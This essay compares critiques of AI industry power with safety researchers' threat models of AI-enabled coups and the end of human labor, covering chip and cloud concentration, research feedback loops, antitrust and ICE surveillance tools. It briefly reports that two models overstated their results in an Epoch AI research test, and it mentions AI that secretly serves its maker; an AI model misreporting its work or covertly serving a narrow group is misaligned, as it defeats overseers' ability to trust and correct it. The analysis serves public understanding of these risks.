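# Whether Today's Mechanisms of AI Power Lead to AI-Enabled Coups and the End of Human Labor

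## Two accounts of AI and concentrated power

Power concentration is a shift of control over important decisions to fewer people, with fewer checks on them. Two groups of writers connect it with artificial intelligence (AI). Critics of the AI industry look at companies and governments as they are now, including who owns the data centers, who watches whom, and who sets wages. Some AI safety researchers look at what a few people could do with AI far more capable than today's, up to overthrowing a government or running an economy without workers. If the processes that the critics describe continued, would they lead to the outcomes that the safety researchers fear?

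Two texts published within about two months of each other in 2025 differ in how much their warnings depend on the quality of AI technology. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) wrote *Artificial Power*, a long survey of the AI industry, for the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York. They warn of a future that disenfranchises large parts of the public "whether or not the technology even works well". Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* for Forethought, a research organization concerned with the arrival of very advanced AI. They name three risk factors for a seizure of power and state that all three need AI "much more advanced" than the AI of April 2025, so their account depends almost entirely on how good the technology becomes.

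### Power from technology that may not work

AI Now argues that even a system that performs badly gives power to whoever decides to use it, while the harm falls on the people it judges. Brennan and colleagues give the case of Michigan, which spent $47 million on software to detect benefit fraud. The state accused more than 60,000 residents, and 70 percent of the software's determinations were wrong. People learned of such errors, and got redress, by going to court. In another case, hundreds of hospitals installed a tool for predicting sepsis without anyone first verifying its vendor's claim that it was 80 percent accurate. Researchers at the University of Michigan later measured its accuracy at 63 percent. Brennan and colleagues make their strongest claim about the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. They argue that it doesn't matter whether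 the department really used AI, because the promise of AI-driven efficiency was enough to get it access to federal agencies' databases.

These cases show that someone can gain power from a bad system, but not that a good system would give as much. AI Now chose cases of failure to argue against the industry, and it does not try to show that a good system would give the same amount of power.

The critics' account has three parts, and market control is the broadest. Brennan and colleagues date it from around 2012, when it became clear that models improved if developers trained them on more data with more computing power. The largest technology companies already had both, and they moved quickly to hire the talent as well. Developers without their own data centers have to rent them. Microsoft, for instance, supplied OpenAI with cheap computing in return for a share of OpenAI's revenue and a commitment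 to buy billions of dollars more computing. Data center owners earn money whether or not the products that run there succeed.

Brennan and colleagues turn next to surveillance. They write that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us", meaning that employers, landlords and officials apply it to people who often do not know about it and can seldom object. One of their examples is a database that the software company Palantir built for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Agents can use it to filter people by hundreds of categories, such as physical characteristics and place of employment, and it connects to other government records.

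The remaining pillar is the weakening of labor. Amazon tracks its warehouse workers by the minute and can fire those who collect thirty minutes of "time off task" on three separate days within a year. Ride-hailing companies use algorithms to pay drivers different amounts for the same work. Workers also face the threat of replacement. The payments company Klarna claimed its chatbot could do the work of 700 people, and by 2025 it had cut its headcount by 38 percent. Brennan and colleagues consider fears of displacement justified regardless of how well AI performs, since employers use the promise of productivity to break up and eliminate jobs. In nearly all of these cases, though, people still do the work, only on worse terms.

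### The outcomes that safety researchers fear

Safety researchers study extreme outcomes from AI far more capable than today's. Many worry mostly about AI that escapes human control. Fewer study how a small group could use AI to take power. Two outcomes matter most in that work. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI for work that used to need many human supporters. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators now need soldiers, officials and workers. AI that did those jobs and obeyed one person would end that need. Full obsolescence of human labor is the point at which machines can do every job at lower cost than people. This is a much stronger condition than mass unemployment or falling pay, which could happen while people were still cheaper for some jobs. The two outcomes are connected because AI workers could make a general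 strike useless after a coup.

Writers on these subjects often use the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes society and the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because it is defined by its effects, the term avoids the dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. AGI has no settled meaning. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, the term dates from 1997, and an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft later tied it to $100 billion in profits. "Transformative" also has a weakness here. AI could meet the definition without making anyone obsolete, since the industrial revolution transformed nearly everything and still left most people with work.

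In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (July 2026), Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favors, even when others resist. Under their definition, concentration is extreme if AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and if the resulting order sustains itself so well that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The power may be economic, political or military, or it may be control over what people know and believe.

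AI Now's evidence covers much of the acquisition of power and some of the disempowerment in this definition, but the two accounts differ on entrenchment. Brennan and colleagues call the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption", and they are encouraged by a federal court's 2024 finding that Google held an illegal monopoly in internet search. Power that judges can still break up is not extreme in Stead and Hobbs's sense. It would become extreme only if the judges, or the voters and workers behind them, lost the ability to check it. Stead and Hobbs list "human redundancy" among the ways this might happen. People have always had some hold over their rulers because rulers needed their labor, military service and cooperation with the law, and automation could remove each of these needs.

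### Who the critics are

The critics differ among themselves. The AI Now Institute works on policy and on alliances with unions and local campaigns, and it wants governments to restrain the companies. It does not dismiss all safety concerns. In November 2026 it described its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, as separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointing to the established field of risk assessment.

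Others, including Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres, criticize the idea of AGI itself. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) cites both among researchers who contest the motives, values and scientific standing of claims about AGI. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at Gebru's institute, criticize the origins and meaning of the term in *Foolhardy at best and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an excerpt from their book *The AI Con* (2025). The book argues more broadly that the fanfare around AI exists to sell products. *The Myth of AGI*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that claims about AGI are a cover for abandoning the current social contract. One of its examples is former Google chief executive Eric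 Schmidt, who said that AI's emissions were no cause for worry because AGI would solve climate change.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a different view of capability from Bender and Hanna. Their book *AI Snake Oil* sounds similarly dismissive, but their later paper *AI as Normal Technology* accepts that AI may matter as much as electricity did. They doubt that its effects will come suddenly. Prospect magazine presented them as the sober alternative to forecasters such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AI to become enormously powerful and possibly dangerous. Despite their differences, these people do work together. *Artificial Power* lists both Gebru and Narayanan among those who gave contributions and feedback, along with Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

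Relations between the critics and the safety researchers are poor. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* charges that people who talk of existential risk from AGI have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, since they make flawed systems look all-powerful and feed the idea of an arms race with China. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies to a cruder form of this charge, that companies invent the danger to raise their stock price or to get rules that shut out competitors. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. He adds that heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.

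That is a good answer to the claim about motives, but it does not answer AI Now's claim about effects, because a sincere warning can still attract investors. Neither claim helps determine whether market control, surveillance and weak labor lead to coups or to the end of work, since a prediction can be useful to a company and also be correct.

### What it would mean to extrapolate

The AI Now Institute treats AGI mostly as a sales pitch, but *The AGI Mythology* briefly considers what would happen if it arrived. The report argues that the drive for scale entrenched the handful of companies that already controlled data and computing power, and says that power would grow still more concentrated in their hands "if AGI ever were achieved". It gives no argument for this last claim, and half a sentence is too little to rely on heavily. The remark does show that AI Now doubts AGI will be achieved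 but thinks far more capable AI would make today's strong firms stronger. Davidson and colleagues expect something that sounds different, a ruler or executive who no longer needs other people at all. Whether that is the same forecast carried further or a separate one depends on what "extrapolating" means, and it can mean at least three things.

The simplest possibility is that the same process grows stronger. For most of the nineteenth century, for example, mechanization increased the use of horses. Railways carried goods between towns, and horses hauled them to and from the stations. Horses also pulled the new reaping machines. American farms had roughly 26 million horses and mules around the time of the First World War, and a forecast extending the trend from 1890 would have been about right for a generation.

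A process can also cross a threshold, a level of capability or deployment at which it starts to work in a fundamentally different way. For decades, machines took over tasks from horses, but cheaper transport made the hauling that only horses could do more valuable. Then tractors and trucks became cheap and reliable enough to do that hauling too. Machines were still taking over tasks, but this now destroyed the demand for horses that it had earlier created, and by 1960 about 3 million horses were left. To foresee this decline in 1910, one had to look at engines rather than the number of horses.

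Or the outcome may need a process that the account leaves out. Mechanization explains why the work of horses lost its value, but their numbers soon fell so far partly because people owned them, decided how many to breed, and sent many of the others to slaughter. Workers are not owned in this way, and they have votes, relatives who would object to such treatment, and in some cases savings. An argument that people will lose power because their labor has lost its value therefore also needs claims about who governs and how, which economics alone will not supply.

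The line between a threshold and an added process is not always clear. The gasoline engine, for example, could fairly be called either more mechanization or a new invention. One workable test is whether the critics' account already includes the quantity that changes. AI Now's account includes the share of tasks that employers hand to software, so a rise in that share until no tasks are left for people would be a threshold. A general who means to overthrow the constitution and an AI system that secretly serves its maker are additions, because AI Now's account includes neither.

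The meaning of today's figures depends on which of these applies. If the same process only grows stronger, the figures are direct evidence about the future, and AI Now's remedies (antitrust cases, worker organizing, strict rules for companies) also work against the extreme outcomes. If there is a threshold ahead, steady figures offer little reassurance. If the extreme outcomes require an additional process, AI Now could be right about everything it describes and no coup would follow. Conversely, a competition authority might be satisfied with a market of several companies of similar capability, but Davidson and colleagues see a serious risk of a coup even there, though they think a single leading AI project would make one much likelier.

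AI Now's position on novelty is mixed. Brennan and colleagues say that AI "rehashes an old playbook" but also that it "introduces new dynamics and accelerants". Sarah Myers West, one of the three authors, leans toward novelty in AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, where she says the push to put AI everywhere is granting companies and the people who run them "new kinds of power". This allows for a threshold in how widely AI is deployed. A threshold in how capable AI is fits less easily into an account in which the technology need not work well, and here the difference between the two texts matters in practice. Michigan's software could accuse tens of thousands of innocent people because a state agency backed its output and acted on it. Software that bad could not replace a soldier who refuses an order, or keep a power station running after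 the staff have walked out.

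## Market control: from a few suppliers to one dominant developer

An AI product reaches its users through a chain of companies. One designs the chips, another manufactures them, and a third installs them in data centers and rents them out. A developer trains a model on the rented machines, and someone distributes the model to customers. A few firms hold most of the business at each stage, and they could continue to do so even if models got no better than today's. But large market shares alone would not put a single developer far ahead of all the others.

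### Who holds each layer

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. Stead and Hobbs put its share of AI chip sales at 83 percent by value in the first quarter of 2026. Such figures are estimates, because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. In *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, the high end of most estimates is about twice the low end. Measuring by value can also overstate Nvidia's share of computing power, because Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay but prices the chips Google designs for itself at what Google pays its suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), those Google chips supply almost a fifth of the world's AI computing power.

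Nvidia relies on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make its chips. Stead and Hobbs say TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, puts the share above 90 percent. The number seems to come from a different measure. In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association reported that Taiwan as a whole had 92 percent of the manufacturing capacity for chips below 10 nanometers, and South Korea had the rest. TSMC now sells 2-nanometer chips.

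TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives a firmer figure, putting TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking revenue at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung second at 5.9 percent. That total includes cheap, older chips, so TSMC's share of advanced chips is probably higher. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more and more openly on its October earnings call. The consultancy BCG forecast in 2024 that the United States would have 28 percent of advanced capacity by 2032, up from nearly zero in 2022. This would spread factories among countries, though not necessarily among companies.

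Most of the finished chips go to a few American firms. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent. Stead and Hobbs attribute more than two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but by Epoch AI's estimate those three cannot have much more than 60 percent, because Meta has roughly 10 of the 71 points.

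OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from companies like these. Even rivals rent to each other. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one data center and part of another from Elon Musk's xAI, which sells a competing model.

The cost of building a model keeps the number of developers small. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in the billions of dollars. The developer spends that money before the first sale. If training costs $3 billion, a developer with a million customers has to recover $3,000 from each, while one with 100 million needs only $30 from each and can undercut the smaller firm. Makers of ordinary software benefit even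 more from having many customers, since another copy costs them almost nothing. But an AI developer pays for computing every time a customer asks a question, and much of that payment goes to whoever owns the data center.

The last layer is distribution. Google puts its Gemini model into its search engine, and Microsoft puts its Copilot assistant into office software that businesses already use. Brennan and colleagues argue that cheap models would strengthen such firms, because a company that controls access to customers gains when the product it distributes costs less. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that was comparable to OpenAI's latest but had needed far less computing power. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

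### Investment that returns as cloud spending

Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all own part of Anthropic. Amazon and Google are also its main suppliers of computing. If Amazon invests a dollar and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's machines, Amazon gets the dollar back as revenue and still holds the shares. OpenAI's deal with Microsoft worked in a similar way. Brennan and colleagues write that, as of mid-2025, Microsoft received 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI also paid Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for its services.

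These arrangements leave developers exposed if sales slow. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) pointed to the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, which shows that its cloud contracts bind it for years but its customers can leave at any time. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put the company's commitments at $441 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in the filing for computing alone.

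New cloud companies depend on the old ones too. CoreWeave, which Nvidia backs, seemed to offer developers another place to rent computing power. But when it went public in 2025, its accounts showed heavy debt and almost complete reliance on large technology companies such as Microsoft, which were renting its machines to meet their own excess demand.

### AI Now's forecasts after eighteen months

Brennan and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the main players, Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, had hardly changed in two years. They expected the pursuit of scale to keep the market in a few hands, and so far it has. The three companies with the best models in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were all on that list, but their relative positions have changed a great deal. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion little more than a year later.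 AI Now had described it as a challenger backed by Amazon and Google, which is still true but now gives little idea of its size.

Its judgment on profits has held up less well. Brennan and colleagues wrote that no profit-making uses of large AI models existed or were "even on the horizon". Anthropic then found one in software. Companies wanted models that could write code and carry out long tasks, and Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable. He reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year and attributes an $80 billion loss in the accounts to the company's rising share value.

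OpenAI fits AI Now's description better. The Next Web (November 2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported that it took in almost three times as much in the third quarter as a year earlier and still had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. By the end of November its annualized revenue was about $50 billion and had barely moved in two months, according to Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*

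AI Now also called the boom a bubble, but nobody can settle whether it is one while prices are still high. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. The shares fell below the offer price within a week but stood about 45 percent above it by December 4. Days after the offering, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to global financial risks. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in the year. The Bank thought share prices still looked stretched and depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expected.

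A crash would not necessarily weaken the largest firms' control of the market. Brennan and colleagues expect these firms to survive one, because they could use many of their data centers for other things and let some leases lapse. They may be too confident, because AI spending now consumes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. But a developer with very large cloud contracts and no other business would be in more danger than Google or Amazon. A crash could therefore leave fewer developers, and the survivors might be the ones that own data centers.

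### How a short lead could become a long one

Growth alone points toward a market with a few very large companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started from 20 percent and quadrupled their computing each year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80 percent within five years. They could then take little more from others, and could grow only as fast as the industry built new data centers. Even under these generous assumptions, there would be two large companies, each with a strong rival.

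Some safety researchers expect one developer to pull ahead of the others because of a research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Developers now improve their models by buying more computing power and paying people to find better methods. If a model could do the researchers' work, a developer could run many thousands of copies of it. Those copies would find better methods and produce a better model, whose copies would do the next round of research faster. This self-reinforcing process is called an intelligence explosion.

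In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why they expect such an acceleration. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year because the number of researchers grows slowly. AI's capacity for mental work is growing more than 500 times faster than humans'. This hardly affects the total while AI contributes little, but once AI's contribution rivals the human one, the total starts to grow nearly as fast as AI's. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would speed up less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. This partly applies to AI research, because testing an idea at full scale can require an expensive training run, and thousands of artificial researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips.

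*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the leading companies have been within a few months of each other for about two years, and that customers can easily switch between them. Cotra argues that if the loop greatly accelerated AI research, the same lead of a few months would mean a much larger difference between their products. Cotra gives no figures, but if capability doubles every *D*, a company that is ahead by a time *L* is 2 to the power *L*/*D* times as capable as its rival. The table treats three months as twelve weeks.

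| Capability doubles every | Twelve-week lead | Four-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 24 weeks (about six months) | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 12 weeks | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 weeks | 8 times | 2 times |
| 2 weeks | 64 times | 4 times |

A rival three months behind the leader has a slightly worse product when the doubling time is six months, but is six doublings behind when the doubling time is two weeks.

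Capability has no natural unit, so a factor of 64 is hard to interpret. One rough guide is effective training compute, which combines computing power with improvements in method. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it rose by a factor of 100,000 to a million between GPT-2, a barely coherent OpenAI model from 2019, and GPT-4 about four years later. That is 17 to 20 doublings, so a factor of 64, or six doublings, would be about a third of the way from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They also estimate that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year, so it doubles in less than four months and a three-month lead already amounts to a factor of about 1.8. The dangerous rows of the table require a pace several times faster than this.

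A lead also lasts only as long as progress keeps accelerating. If progress slowed after a burst, the follower would reach the same level of capability three months later. The lead's effect would then depend mostly on what the leader had done in the meantime, including whether it had kept its best model for its own staff.

### Whether the loop has begun

AI developers intend to build the loop. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making it the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the effort fails. But intentions are poor evidence of results, and measurements so far suggest that AI helps a good deal with research without making it much faster.

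In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

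Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, sounded more excited a few weeks later. In *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International (November 2026) reported that he called recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true, because if improvements are getting harder to find, AI might contribute a lot to each new model and still only keep progress at its old pace. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, but Kavukcuoglu may have seen a change that came after them.

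Writing code is also only part of research, and models have been worse at coming up with ideas. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent one. In October, the models mostly lacked this ability, which the loop depends on most, though this is a single task and models improve quickly.

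### What keeps rivals close

Copying is the main force against a single winner. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give customers an alternative to the leaders, and the best ones are Chinese. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies that have adopted Chinese models. The models are cheap and easy to customize. The Republican committee chairs who issued the report see this as a security risk and want more American open models. The adoption is a good sign for competition among developers, because it is hard to overcharge a company that can download a good model for free.

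Chinese developers have caught up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is unclear how much this has helped. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an American official who considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

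Copying would matter even more if research sped up, as the table shows. At a doubling every two weeks, a rival that cut its delay from twelve weeks to four would reduce the leader's advantage from 64 times to 4. But distillation requires access to the stronger model's outputs, so a company could prevent it by no longer selling its best model. Its incentive to do so would be greatest when its lead was growing fastest. Competition offers some protection today because OpenAI and Anthropic have to sell what they build to pay for their computing. A developer with another source of money, or one that gained more from using its AI for research than from selling it, would be under less pressure to sell.

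### Antitrust and a duty to sell

AI Now favors breaking up large technology companies. Breakups could help new developers by weakening the cloud owners' hold on them and opening routes to customers. Brennan and colleagues point to the chip designer ARM, which Nvidia tried and failed to buy, and which then went public and did well on its own.

Antitrust cases are slow, however. The search case against Google took almost four years to reach the 2024 ruling that encouraged the AI Now Institute. When the court chose remedies in September 2025, it rejected the government's request that Google sell the Chrome browser. AI Now objected that the court had emphasized the importance of generative AI to the search market and then dismissed its actual effects. A five-year case can shape the market in which a feedback loop starts, including how many developers are near the front, but it could do little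 about a lead that grew to a factor of 64 within months. Competition law also deals mainly with what companies sell, and a developer that kept its best model to itself would have no market share from that model.

Cotra proposes for that case that a company should have to sell to anyone any model it uses internally, and that an outside body should check that it does. Rivals could then use the leader's model in their own research, so a new model would speed up everyone's work at about the same time. The rule would need a strict deadline, because with a doubling every two weeks, two weeks of private use would give the company a twofold advantage. Price and quality would also matter. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently worsen its product's answers for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but a company could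 technically obey Cotra's rule while selling rivals a slower or weaker version. The leader would also still have its own data centers or contracts, and could run more copies than its customers could afford.

The rule would be hardest to defend for dangerous models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld from the public its Claude Mythos model, which could find weaknesses in important software. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complained that the restriction kept independent experts from checking the company's claims. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to sell the model to everyone or stop using it, and selling it would have helped criminals as well as the people who repair software. Some exception for dangerous abilities seems unavoidable, but a company that wanted to keep a model private would have a strong incentive to claim that exception.

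Cotra is wary of the simpler policy of keeping several companies evenly matched, because it would be hard to engineer and a tighter race leaves less time for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. A company twelve weeks ahead could spend eight of them on safety tests and still be in front, while a company one week ahead could not. Sarah Myers West of AI Now has a similar complaint about the present market, which she called a "race to the bottom" in September 2026, though her answer is regulation. Konwinski disagrees with the assumption that AI is safer when fewer people control it. He argues that safety comes from error correction, and that more researchers should be able to study the best models and challenge the companies' mistakes.

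Both sides have a point, because access to a model is separate from the number of companies racing to build the next one. A university that buys the leader's model adds scrutiny, while a rival developer that buys it adds both scrutiny and competition. Helping rivals catch up does increase safety risks, but a long lead only allows the leader to be careful and doesn't require it. That risk is therefore a stronger argument for rules that bind every developer than for letting one of them get far ahead.

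### A few giants or one

If the market control that AI Now describes only grows stronger, a handful of companies will become larger and richer, and two of them might come to use most of the world's AI computing power. For one developer to become dominant, there would have to be a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Brennan and colleagues list data, computing power, talent and routes to customers in AI Now's account, but not the speed at which AI improves AI. The loop would begin only if using AI significantly sped up AI development. Google DeepMind could hand most of its coding to AI without reaching that threshold, and the available evidence indicates that developers are still below it in October 2026. Today's market would still limit who could cross it first, because only a company with billions of dollars and a very large supply of chips could try.

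## Surveillance: from watching people to controlling them

To control people by watching them, a government has to collect data, identify the people in it, choose targets, and send someone to act against them. AI has made the early steps much cheaper. The last step is often an arrest, which people still have to make.

### US immigration enforcement, step by step

AI Now's most detailed example of state surveillance is US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which already had a Palantir database linked to other government records. Brennan and colleagues describe another Palantir platform, ImmigrationOS, due by September 2025. It would reportedly add data from the Social Security Administration, the tax authority and the health department, some of which the Department of Government Efficiency had obtained without following legal procedures. ICE also buys data in bulk from commercial brokers.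 Combining these records lets officials use them in ways the people they describe never expected. For example, an immigrant who gives the tax authority a home address to pay taxes may also be giving it to the officers who make immigration arrests.

Agents identify people in the street with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans faces. According to an internal government document cited in 404 Media's *You Can’t Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE’s Facial Recognition App*, nobody may decline a scan, and the government will keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of US citizens. Agents had used the app more than 100,000 times by early 2026. Local police have a related app, which gives an officer an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

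404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that the app gave two different wrong names for one detained woman. One case doesn't show how often the app is wrong, but ICE has called its results a "definitive" determination of immigration status, so even a rare error could lead to someone being wrongly detained.

ICE chooses targets partly with another Palantir app, ELITE, which maps possible deportees and gives each home address a confidence score out of 100. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reported that the government never published the legally required privacy assessment for ELITE. ICE also used an older tool to score detainees' risk. Brennan and colleagues write that ICE at several points set this tool not to recommend release for anyone, which led to a lawsuit in 2020. With that setting, the recommendation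 no longer depended on a detainee's risk, but officials still had a score to cite when they kept someone detained.

ICE then pays private contractors to find people. YAC News' *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (2026) reports that ICE sends contractors up to 50,000 names a month and pays bonuses for finding someone within seven or 14 days. The American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, says these contracts could be worth $1.2 billion over two years. Contractors must first try all the technology they have, and may then watch people in person and photograph their homes.

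Two-thirds of the people ICE arrested on the street in December 2025 and January 2026 had no criminal record. The Deportation Data Project at the University of California got these figures from ICE through a lawsuit. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, accused the project of cherry-picking and said that nearly 70 percent of ICE arrests were of criminals. Both could be roughly right, since DHS counted all arrests, not only those on the street. Neither figure measures how many arrests began with software.

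ICE has also kept records on people who observe its operations. An agent in Maine entered observers' photographs and license plates into a case database that Palantir built. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) uses court records to trace how such entries can reach officers who screen travelers at the border. In *Mobile Fortify* (2026), the advocacy group Just Futures Law cites reports of agents telling protesters that "their faces would be added to a database". DHS denies keeping a database of protesters. That denial could be accurate even if agents put protesters in a general database, and one agent's entries don't establish a policy. Still, a system that the government justified as a way to find deportable immigrants now holds records on some of the government's critics.

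### Facial recognition and protest in China

None of this establishes that surveillance prevents opposition. The best test is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which compared 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in China from 2014 to 2020 with local police purchases of facial recognition. Police bought more in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

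Places with more unrest may also have been growing or modernizing faster, and so might have bought the technology anyway. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test this possibility. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped predict whether a given place would have unrest too. Police also bought more after unrest that the weather had helped cause, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

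It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused protest. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how much unrest followed the same protest-friendly weather in places whose police already had more or less of the technology. One standard deviation more facial recognition cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut it by at least half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, so the result probably doesn't just reflect modern or well-run local government.

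The estimate is imprecise, however. In the basic version, the 95 percent confidence interval for facial recognition alone runs from roughly zero to about half. Although the weather is effectively random, the purchases are not, so police who bought more may also have cracked down in ways nobody measured. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

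They also found that in the two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a supplier produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 49 percent. Many were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression therefore paid for better products, which police elsewhere could buy. The US government, too, pays for invention as well as finished tools. *New Report Highlights Growing Partnership Between Surveillance Tech and ICE* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) describes a billion-dollar research incubator at DHS, though spending alone is not evidence of the same effect.

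### Fewer protests, but not clearly longer rule

A government can suppress protests and still fall. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) studied both protests and government survival in the world's dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. They combined expert ratings of how much each government censored, monitored or shut down social media and the internet into an index. A one-point rise on the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of any protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58 percent.

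The results for survival were weaker. Dictatorships with more digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse each year, against a baseline of 3.7%, but this result was not statistically significant under other methods. When a dictatorship increased its digital repression, its chance of collapse hardly changed. The data include only 41 collapses, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. The index covers control of the internet but not facial recognition, and the data end before governments had modern language models.

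Frantz and colleagues found that torture and political killings rose after governments increased digital repression, probably because they could better identify whom to attack. In Egypt, the government installed spyware on dissidents' phones and used what it learned to arrest at least 33 opposition figures.

### The cost of reading everything

Surveillance used to need a huge number of people. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one spy for every 66 citizens. A country of 100 million people would need about 1.5 million spies to match that ratio.

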